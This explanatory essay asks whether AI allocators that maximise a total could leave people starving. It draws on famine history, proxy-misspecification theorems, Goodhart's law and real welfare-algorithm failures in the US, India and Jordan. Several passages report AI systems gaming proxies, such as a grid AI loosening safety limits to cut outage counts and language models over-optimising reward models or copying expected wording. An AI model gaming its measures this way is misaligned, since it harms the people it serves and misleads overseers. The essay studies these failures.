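Hayek assumed that much of what a shopkeeper or shipper knows cannot be passed on to others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could turn this knowledge into data that others can copy, and could also let a central office process far more data at once.

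Their model compares central and local ownership in an organisation such as a chain of cafés. If only the local managers can know what their customers like, they should own the cafés, because they will then put more effort into finding out. If that knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership may do better because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. For a chain of N similar cafés, of which headquarters can process information about K, central ownership is certain to produce more when

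λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on extra effort, and α is the share of the unmultiplied return that a manager could get without headquarters. With 10 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must be more than 6.2 if headquarters can keep track of only two cafés. If it can keep track of all 10, a λ of about 1.25 is enough.

Retailers began moving in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that company databases now record surplus stock and half-empty lorries, which are much like Hayek's examples.

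This evidence shows that Hayek's claim depends partly on the technology of the time and is already partly out of date. But Karadimas (2023) argues that individual preferences often depart from the standard measures planners use, and that even advanced AI cannot recover much of this local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves note that machine-learning systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data. Famine is such a situation in most countries, so a system trained on ordinary years could forecast grain demand very accurately and still fail to detect that people in a village have started eating their seed grain.

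Walmart is also an imperfect model for a planned economy. Ova observes that it plans internally but competes at prices that other firms help to set. If it stocks the wrong goods, its customers can shop elsewhere, while a Chinese peasant in 1959 had no other lawful place to get grain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula compares the total value each arrangement produces, so it doesn't show who receives that value.

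### A simulated planner against a simulated market

Fernández Salguero's June 2026 benchmark compares planning and markets in computer-generated economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3%, uses Leontief's equations to calculate the necessary output and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust output and prices over ten rounds. A separate program scores both on 11 kinds of failure, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. It combines these scores into a single loss for each of many sets of weights, and a lower loss is better.

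The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a second version of the market with smoother prices and more emergency supply. The planner did better in every economy and under every set of weights. In a simulated fuel and transport crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market.

Fernández Salguero then checked how the simulation worked and found that it favoured the planner in several ways:

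- In the economy he examined, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm. The program had assigned firms to sectors at random, and no firm could move into an empty one. The planner could produce in all 150.
- The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so nothing the planner did could worsen that part of its score.
- The planner used the table of which goods each industry needs. Market firms ignored it, so they did not have to buy materials, but they could not respond to shortages further up the supply chain either.
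- The scoring program treated all the planner's output as available to final users, including goods that other industries would use up. This is like counting seed grain as food.

Fernández Salguero ran another 100 simulated economies, and the planner did better than the market in all of them. The result was therefore not luck, but they all had the same flaws. The planner also had a rule that raised the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand whenever capacity allowed, while the market had no rationing or public reserves. He rightly concludes that the crisis result measures the benefit of that rule and cannot show that planning itself is better.

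The benchmark's test of honest reporting has a similar weakness. In the test, 1,500 people each exaggerated their needs by between 15% and 140%. The program compared their claims with an independent estimate, caught 91% of them and imposed penalties that left liars worse off on average. But because everyone lied at once, and each person's share depended on their claim relative to the average claim, much of the gain from lying cancelled out. Under the same formula, a person of average need who exaggerated by 20% while everyone else was honest would gain about 18% if the independent estimate was accurate, because the heavier penalty applies only to claims more than 24% away from the estimate.

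### What faster data could have changed in a famine

In the Chinese quota example, one region goes hungry because the planners fix the quotas before they know the harvest. Dividing the bad harvest by three would have saved the region, and that takes no computer. A clerk with an abacus could have done a similar calculation for every county in China.

If Beijing had received reliable county figures in October 1959, it could have based the quotas on the actual crop. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that rigid quotas caused about a third of the famine deaths, which roughly indicates how many deaths better data could have prevented if leaders had acted on it. Accurate figures for 1958 would also have removed the main argument for planting less grain in 1959.

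Mises's argument applies better to the fall in the harvest than to the division of the grain. When officials sent farm workers to make steel, China had no free market in labour or grain to show how much food was being lost as a result. A shadow price could have shown this loss. In the farm example, each day of labour taken from the fields means 20 kilograms less food. Even for this problem, a rough answer needed little computing, since anyone in a village could see crops rotting with nobody to harvest them.

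Better data and faster computers would not have changed how much grain the state wanted for itself. A solver treats that amount as fixed and divides the rest. Suppose the state in the quota example insists on exporting 60 tons in the bad year. That leaves 276 of the 336 tons, and even the fairest division gives each place only 92 of the 100 tons it needs, so all of them go hungry. China, for example, was still exporting grain in 1960.

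In 1943, the British war cabinet was short of ships. Linear programming is well suited to assigning ships to cargoes, but if the objective had counted only military supplies, the best solution would have sent no grain to Bengal.

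## How could an AI that maximises a total leave some people with nothing?

A shipping program that sent Bengal no grain could still have been working as its designers intended. An AI allocator that maximises a total can likewise leave some people with nothing, for four separate reasons. The total may be equally high whoever gets the goods. The objective may omit something people need, or some of the people. A measure that once tracked need may stop doing so when the system starts maximising it. Or the system may measure need in money, so that the needs of people who have no money don't count.

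### A total that ignores distribution

Suppose an AI allocator has 300 tons of grain for three districts, A, B and C, and each district needs 70 tons to arrive. On the roads to A and B, 95% of the grain gets through. On the road to C, thieves and damp destroy half of it. If a, b and c are the tons sent to each district, an allocator that maximises tons delivered must

maximise 0.95a + 0.95b + 0.5c, subject to a + b + c ≤ 300, with no amount below zero.

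Moving a ton from C to A always raises the total by 0.45 tons, however hungry C is and however full A's stores are, so the plan with the highest total sends C nothing. It delivers 285 tons, for example 142.5 each to A and B, which is twice what they need. If 96% of the grain sent to A got through, the plan with the highest total would send all 300 tons there, and B would get nothing either.

The allocator could instead give each extra ton less value the more a district already has. One common way is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the deliveries:

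ln(0.95a) + ln(0.95b) + ln(0.5c).

Since ln(0.5c) equals ln 0.5 + ln c, the delivery rates only add constants, and the task is the same as maximising ln a + ln b + ln c. An extra ton adds more to this sum where the allocator is sending less, so the best plan sends the same amount to every district.

| What the allocator maximises | Tons sent to A, B and C | Tons delivered to A, B and C | Total delivered |
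|---|---|---|---|
| Tons delivered | 150, 150, 0 | 142.5, 142.5, 0 | 285 |
| Sum of logarithms | 100, 100, 100 | 95, 95, 50 | 240 |

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number, so maximising this objective never leaves a district with nothing. But C still gets 20 tons less than it needs, while A and B each get 25 tons more than they need, even though 300 tons would be enough for all three. The figure of 70 tons is not in the formula, so it doesn't affect which plan scores best.

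Making the allocator optimise less hard would not solve this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) suggests using quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. But the plans that deliver the most grain are the ones that send C the least. If an allocator that counts tons delivered chose at random from the best 10% of all the ways to divide the grain, it would send C at most about 15 tons, of which 8 would arrive.

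China's grain procurement was partly similar. Its target was total tons collected, and counties where grain was easier to collect tended to suffer more. The similarity is limited because fixed quotas endanger productive regions even in the benevolent-planner model, where each extra kilogram counts for less than the one before. Officials in Bengal made a different mistake by treating a total as evidence that people could eat.

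### Needs that the objective omits

Even an objective that shares things out evenly can do so only for the things it includes. The computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens to everything else. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. The model makes these assumptions:

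- People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute.
- No attribute sᵢ can fall below its minimum, bᵢ.
- The AI system pursues a proxy that is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only some of the L attributes. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

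Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its highest value.

The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an attribute can be one person's well-being. An allocator with data only on registered households would omit unregistered people from the total it maximises. If the attribute is the food each household receives, its minimum is zero, so an omitted household could get no food.

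Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed a second theorem about harm because minimising an omitted attribute does not always make things worse overall. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

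The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u, which exists by compactness. If an omitted attribute can fall further, the system can reduce it to raise the proxy again. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually push utility below u.

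Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak, because a high enough minimum for the omitted attribute prevents the harm, and too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition. Maximising the proxy must end in a loss if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. This condition fits famine well, because few people would think any gain elsewhere makes up for letting a village starve.

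One of Neth's examples has two attributes, x and y, which can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best state has both at about 3.32, while maximising the proxy leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, so Neth counts this as an improvement. But if x and y are the well-being of two households, one of them has lost everything. True utility doesn't reflect this loss separately because it is also a total, which ignores distribution.

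The first theorem also depends on the assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources, but food and output do not always compete. Chinese peasants grew less grain when they were too weak to work, so a planner who cared only about future harvests would still have had a reason to feed them. That reason applies only to people whose work raises the total, not to the old, the sick or anyone whose labour the system can replace.

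The danger remains even if an AI system's objective includes everything people value, because it may weigh those things differently than people do. Cross and colleagues studied proxies of this kind. If some state on the frontier of possible trade-offs is very bad for people, then some such proxy will lead there. In their example, an AI system buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Similarly, a war cabinet could give Bengali lives some weight in its shipping plan and still send no grain if that weight was too small.

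Cross and colleagues also show that a small error can be enough to cause harm. At a railway junction with four possible settings, a system can assign three of them exactly the same values as its designers do and still cause a crash if it assigns the highest value to the fourth. They prove that such harmful proxies exist, but they don't show how often training would produce one.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe for a highly capable system. A less capable system with the same objective could still do some good. In one of their examples, an AI system managing an electricity grid tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective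 shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

Their main theorem assumes that the system can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is unrealistic for food, since a system that learns that hunger is bad in one village can apply this to the next. They partly relax the assumption by letting the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that it would still need a prohibitive amount of information. That argument is more convincing for a program that runs a whole company than for one that divides grain.

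The treatment of villagers in Bengal closely resembles this failure. The schemes for Calcutta's "priority classes" left out village labourers and raised the price of their rice. The main difference is that an allocator may omit people because nobody thought to include them, whereas the British government refused to send ships after officials had told it about the famine.

### Goodhart's law

An objective can include everyone and still use a measure that stops working. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns usually break down when people try to use them to control events. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

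Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement errors. A village with an unusually high measured surplus probably has a large surplus, but the measurement is probably also too high. Suppose true surpluses and measurement errors vary equally and independently, and both follow a bell curve. A village whose measured surplus is 40 tons above average will then have a true surplus only about 20 tons above average. Planners who took the whole measured surplus would take about 20 tons too much. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how large the errors usually are, so *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, says it seems the easiest of the four to overcome.

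In extremal Goodhart, the system enters conditions where the usual relationship between a measure and what it stands for no longer holds. In a normal month, a family that buys little grain may have plenty of its own, so a model trained on normal months would learn that low purchases mean low need. In a famine, the same family may buy little because it has no money.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate. Villages that deliver a lot of grain usually have good harvests, but forcing a village to deliver more does not improve its harvest. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people or systems distort the measure for their own aims, as officials did when they invented record yields in 1958.

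The size of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure is the true goal plus an error. The law is weak if the errors follow a bell curve, but strong if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values. In the strong case, among the highest scores, a higher score means a worse true result. The harvest claims of 1958 had errors of the second kind. A claim of 450 tons of rice a hectare was almost entirely error, and a planner who used such reports to find grain would have searched in the wrong places.

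Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained language models to score well on imperfect copies of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of a measure of how far training had moved the model from its starting point, then fell. Other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model.

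The curve does not always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The danger depends on whether the errors raise the scores of the behaviour that optimisation selects. The paper also reports an experiment by Wahi in which a change to a model's instructions raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was copying the expected wording and had become no more precise at finding defects.

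A measure can also fail because it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can wait at an intermediate step or go on to its real goal. Once it reaches the goal, it must spend a long time elsewhere before it can earn more reward. If the measure gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the system can earn more by staying there. Similarly, an allocator that got a small reward each day for grain in its warehouses, and a large one for feeding people, could keep the grain in store.

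Ryazan's meat target and the Chinese harvest reports are the famine cases closest to Goodhart's law. Officials raised the numbers that their superiors rewarded, and farms in Ryazan lost their breeding stock and villages in China their food. An AI allocator could rely on false reports, as Beijing did, or raise its own score in ways its designers did not want, as Larionov did in Ryazan. The experiments with language models are good evidence that optimisation alone can make a system raise its score in unwanted ways, though they measured text quality, not food distribution.

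### Need measured by willingness to pay

An allocator has to compare one person's need with another's, and money is an easy way to do it. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most they would give up to get it. Auctions allocate goods by willingness to pay, and so do cost-benefit analyses that add up what everyone would pay for each option.

The measure depends on how much money people have. Suppose a person with m coins gets satisfaction ln m from money, and a sack of grain would add v to it. The person will pay up to the price p at which buying the sack leaves him or her no better off:

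ln(m − p) + v = ln m, so p = m × (1 − e⁻ᵛ).

For the same benefit v, someone with a hundred times as much money will therefore pay a hundred times as much. Suppose a labourer with 100 coins would give half of them for the sack, and a merchant with 10,000 coins would give 1%. The labourer bids 50 coins and the merchant bids 100, so the merchant gets the sack. By the formula's measure of satisfaction, the sack would have done the labourer about 69 times as much good. Someone with no money must bid zero whatever the benefit, so an allocator that maximises total willingness to pay gives that person no weight, just as it gives none to someone missing from its data.

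Willingness to pay also has advantages. It shows how strongly people want things, so a planner does not have to guess, and it discourages exaggeration. An auction can be a good way to allocate goods when bidders have similar amounts of money and nobody's life depends on the result. Economists argue that if the winners gain more than the losers lose in money terms, the winners could compensate the losers. But this does not help a hungry person unless somebody actually pays the compensation.

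AI agents could make this kind of allocation much more common. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which personal AI assistants bargain for their users. If two users want the same holiday accommodation, one user's assistant could give way in return for virtual currency to spend on something that user wants more. That works for a holiday because the user can go somewhere else. A family that gives up its food must use the payment to buy other food, and in a famine it may not be able to afford any.

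Tomašev and colleagues warn that users would have unequal budgets, and that some would have assistants with more computing power and better information. They cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A public agency could equalise food budgets by giving everyone the same number of tokens that can be spent only in food auctions. Bids would depend much less on wealth, but people with better assistants could still get more for their tokens, and a large family would need more tokens than a single person.

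This is almost exactly what happened in Bengal, where much of Calcutta could outbid village labourers for rice. The labourers counted for less in the market, though no planner had decided they should. An AI that allocated staple food by willingness to pay could produce the same result, even with perfect data and an honest auction.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Much of this comes from badly chosen objectives, and economists have better ones. A designer can give extra weight to people who have little, collect good data and correct the objective often. In the three-district example, the allocator could maximise the sum, over the districts, of

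d¹⁻ᵖ ÷ (1 − ρ), with the power written p here equal to ρ,

where d is the tons delivered to a district and ρ sets how much extra weight the worst-off receive. If ρ is 0, the sum is simply tons delivered. As ρ approaches 1, the best plan becomes the same as for the sum of logarithms, which delivers 50 tons to C. If ρ is 2, C gets 61 tons. It gets the 70 it needs only when ρ reaches about 7.8. If ρ increases without limit, the allocator ends up maximising the smallest delivery, a rule called maximin, and each district gets about 73 tons.

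So an objective with no floor constraint can feed all three districts if the weight is large enough. This is a strong objection to the claim that maximising must leave someone with nothing. But the weight must be much larger than in the logarithmic formula, and the designer can't find the right value without knowing what each district needs.

Giving the worst-off too much weight can also be dangerous. If only 5% of the grain sent to C arrived, maximin would send it 271 of the 300 tons, and each district would get less than 14. All three would starve, although the grain could have fed A and B. A designer who wants to avoid both results has to decide when helping one person would take too much from others, and no value of ρ makes that decision acceptable to everyone.

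Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show how to measure what an organisation gives up by pursuing such objectives. They studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and compared the decision-maker's gain with several standards of fairness, including maximin, extra weight for disadvantaged groups, and a minimum level for every group. They found that the best possible trade-offs always come from applying cut-offs to each person's predicted chance of success, with separate cut-offs for each group. These trade-offs do not depend on how engineers build the system, so an organisation cannot blame its software for a result that is more unfair than necessary.

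But their measures of fairness use each group's average result, so people within a group can still get nothing. In China, a rule that protected the worst-off province on average could have missed the worst-off villages. A system that targets individuals can have a related problem. One standard formula, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use, counts everyone whose need is above a cut-off equally, so someone in desperate need has no more weight than someone just past the cut-off. Giving the worst-off more weight still could not make up for having too little to distribute.

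Errors in the data can undo the benefit of a good objective. In the original example, under maximin, the allocator sends C about 146 tons because it expects half to arrive. If only 45% arrives, C gets 66 tons and falls short. A wrong population count would do similar damage, and no weight helps people who are missing from the data.

Designers can correct some of these errors by updating the proxy often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can reliably improve people's lives if its designers keep changing the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If designers can also stop it from altering any attribute outside the current proxy, the process leads to the best possible state under further assumptions. If the system might waste resources, the designers' only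 guaranteed protection in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Neth objects that this strategy requires designers to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that designers usually use proxies because they can't do this. The objection is only partly right for famine, because agencies can measure hunger directly, though rarely in every village every month.

Research on language models gives some idea of how well updating works. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a proxy trained to predict an expert model's scores. Each update made the proxy accurate again, but within 200 training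 steps the language model was over-optimising the new version. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much harder to over-optimise. Updating therefore helps most when the corrections are detailed and arrive faster than the system can exploit the remaining errors.

Neth also considers a less demanding rule, which is to pursue the proxy until things start to get worse and then stop. Officials would not need to measure everything, but they would still need to notice the decline and know that the allocator had caused it. Deaths lag behind the loss of food, so officials who waited for the death rate to rise would stop the allocator too late to save many of the victims.

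## Have existing allocation algorithms failed in this way?

Existing allocation systems have wrongly denied help to many people, including food in India, but none has caused a famine. Some only ranked the wrong people first, while others cut off food that families had been receiving and gave them no quick way to get it back.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US hospitals give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

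The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developer had trained the software to predict the next year's medical spending. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

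The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That calculation used patients' actual illnesses, which no hospital could have known in advance. Their experiments with new software, which they trained on the same records to predict different things, are a better guide to what was achievable.

| What the software predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% incurred |
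|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Doctors could have corrected the score, since they saw the patients' records and influenced who enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

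Patients did not apply for the programme, and few would have known a score existed, so they had little to appeal against. The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and spending, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says he wants developers to run such audits before their products reach patients.

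The score measured need by money, as the rice market in Bengal did, so it rated people who had received less care in the past as needing less in future. The study did not measure deaths, but the harm was much smaller than in a famine because patients who missed the programme kept their ordinary care.

### Ration cards in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people through local ration shops. A family needs a ration card to buy it. Some dealers keep part of the grain and sell it illegally, and some people claim rations under false names. The government has tried to reduce these losses with Aadhaar, an identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans.

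Between 2016 and 2018, the eastern state of Jharkhand had shops start checking buyers' fingerprints on machines that needed an internet connection. It also cancelled cards that officials thought belonged to families who did not exist, and cut deliveries to shops that should have had grain left over according to electronic records.

In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the reforms, partly through a trial that introduced the fingerprint checks in randomly chosen areas first. The checks did not reduce theft. Some families had to make extra trips to the shop and lost a day's wages, and those who had not registered an Aadhaar number received about 10% less. The researchers estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms.

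According to The Wire, an Indian news site, officials had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample, but only 26 of these were fake. The other 187, nearly 5% of the sample, belonged to real households that had wrongly lost them. Cards without an Aadhaar link were more likely to be cancelled, but a missing link was poor evidence of fraud.

The cut in deliveries is the closest parallel in these cases to China's grain quotas. Suppose a dealer's customers are due 100 sacks of grain a month and, according to the records, he should still have 40 sacks from earlier months. The state therefore sends 60. If he has already sold the 40 sacks illegally, the customers lose two-fifths of their ration. Chinese villages likewise went short because planners counted on grain that did not exist. Jharkhand dropped the policy after three months. The researchers suggest that it could have avoided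 much of the harm by not deducting grain that went missing before the policy began.

They also found that theft fell considerably while deliveries were lower. Jean Drèze, an economist who has long studied the ration system, told The Wire that this was like shooting at the tyres of cars and counting the reduced traffic as a bonus. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study made the fall look like a result of the randomised trial. They are right that the trial itself found no fall in theft. The later fall is still credible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing periods before and after the policy, and other things could have changed between them.

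### Alleged starvation deaths

Activists have linked a series of deaths in Jharkhand to lost rations. The best-known case is Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in Simdega district in 2017. Her neighbours said the family had no rice and she had been asking for some before she died. The government blamed malaria. The state food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

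The cancellation is therefore well established, but the cause of death is not. Malaria would not rule out hunger as a cause, since many famine victims in Bengal died of malaria after hunger had weakened them. Losing a card does not prove starvation either, because most families who lost one survived. To show how many people the cancellations killed, researchers would need to compare death rates between families who lost their cards and similar families who kept them, but the Jharkhand trial measured lost food rather than deaths.

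### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana relied more heavily on software. In 2016 it introduced Samagra Vedika, a system first built for the police in Hyderabad, to check who qualified for subsidised food. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) gives the fullest account. The system combines up to 30 government databases and checks them for anything that would disqualify a family, such as a car, a shop or a regular job. The databases record names and addresses differently, so the software has to infer which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024), which investigated the system, calls this entity resolution.

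Bismillah Bee's family lost its card in 2016. Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living, applied for a new one. Officials finally rejected her application in 2021 because the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her find the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, but then said her family earned too much, which the reporters found was untrue. With the old card, the family could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees. The same amount cost about 480 rupees at the market price. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

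Officials could overrule the software only if they gave reasons and evidence. The state's head of information technology argued that the earlier system of home visits had been opaque and corrupt. That may be true, but Bee said a visit to her home would have shown that she could not afford a car.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. A petition said that officials had cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. A lower court dismissed the case in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended, but the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for a fresh check. Officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471.

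That is 7.5% of the applications processed. If officials approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back, or 2% of those who had lost them. The share of all cancellations that were wrong could be lower than 7.5%, because families who knew they were ineligible probably did not apply. But it could also be higher, because some eligible families will have moved, died or given up, and officials sometimes trusted the software over good evidence. Some cancellations also came before Samagra Vedika, so the software did not cause every error.

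A low error rate can still produce many wrong cancellations if few recipients are ineligible. Suppose a state has a million card-holding families, 5% of them ineligible, and its software flags 90% of the ineligible families and 2% of the eligible ones. The software will flag 45,000 families correctly and 19,000 wrongly, so about 30% of its accusations are false. If only 1% are ineligible, it will flag 9,000 correctly and 19,800 wrongly. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, says governments have to find enough fraud to justify the cost of the software, which gives them a reason to accept more false accusations.

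In January 2024, Telangana extended the approach by using the same software to check applications for new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Its chief minister has also ordered a single welfare card with an AI profiling system that would eliminate "human interface". South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) describes a letter of protest, written four years after the Supreme Court's order and ten years after Bee lost her card, in which two organisations also ask the state to carry out the Court's directions on field checks.

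One purpose of the new card is to stop pensions automatically once the state has registered the pensioners' deaths. Data errors could make this dangerous. In the northern state of Haryana, an algorithm wrongly listed several thousand living elderly people as dead and stopped their pensions, according to The Star's *Thousands in India go to great lengths to prove they are alive* (2024).

### India's cancellations in 2026

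Large cancellations are not always mistaken. The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) reports that Delhi cancelled about 180,000 cards, which had served 745,000 people. About 144,000 of the cards belonged to families in which, according to tax records, at least one member earned more than 600,000 rupees a year, five times the limit for a whole family at the time. If the government matched the tax records to the right people, these families did not qualify.

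The evidence is weaker when a state infers ineligibility from an unused card. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported that India's central government planned to disable those cards and give families three months to reactivate them by proving their identity. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the first phase covers cards unused for six months.

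Some of these families will have moved away or no longer need the grain. Others may have stopped collecting it because a fingerprint machine rejected them or a dealer turned them away. A family that has enough food in an ordinary year can badly need its card after losing a job or a harvest. Disabling the card does that family no immediate harm, but leaves it unprotected in a bad year unless it can reactivate the card quickly.

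### Jordan's poverty ranking

Jordan's Takaful programme began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays poor families about $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University. The programme first removes families that fail basic eligibility tests. An algorithm then ranks the remaining families from poorest to richest, using 57 indicators to estimate their income and wealth, according to Digital Watch's *Poverty targeting algorithms expose flawed World Bank cash transfer program in Jordan*. The programme pays the poorest families first, until the money runs out.

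*Jordan* (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023) lists household size and ownership of cars, livestock or businesses among the indicators. Such possessions usually suggest that a family is better off, but a poor family may own a shop that earns almost nothing or need an old car to fetch water. AP (2023) reported that the formula excluded some struggling owners of modest businesses. Human Rights Watch based these conclusions in *Automated Neglect* (2023) on interviews and World Bank documents. This is good evidence of how the formula goes wrong, but it does not show how often.

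Appeals are of limited use against this kind of error. A family can prove that it does not own a car, as Bee did, but a family that does own one has to show that the formula gives the car too much weight. According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank has acknowledged problems with poverty targeting and responded by funding technology meant to make it more accurate.

More accurate predictions would help only to a limited extent, because a program cannot reach everyone in need if its money covers too few people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare improving predictions with covering more people, using a simple model in which true and predicted need both follow a bell curve. The quality of the predictions is the share of the variation in need that they explain. The table applies this model to an invented country where 20% of people need help.

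| Share of people the programme can help | Quality of predictions | Share of needy people it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 26% |
| 10% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |

Doubling the number of places helps more here than making the predictions twice as good. Even perfect predictions would leave half of the needy with nothing while the programme covers only 10% of people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that adding places is especially valuable, compared with improving predictions, when a programme is small. Takaful may therefore exclude people as much because of its budget as because of its algorithm. The World Bank has financed similar programmes in other countries, including Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Morocco.

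### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, it divided the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

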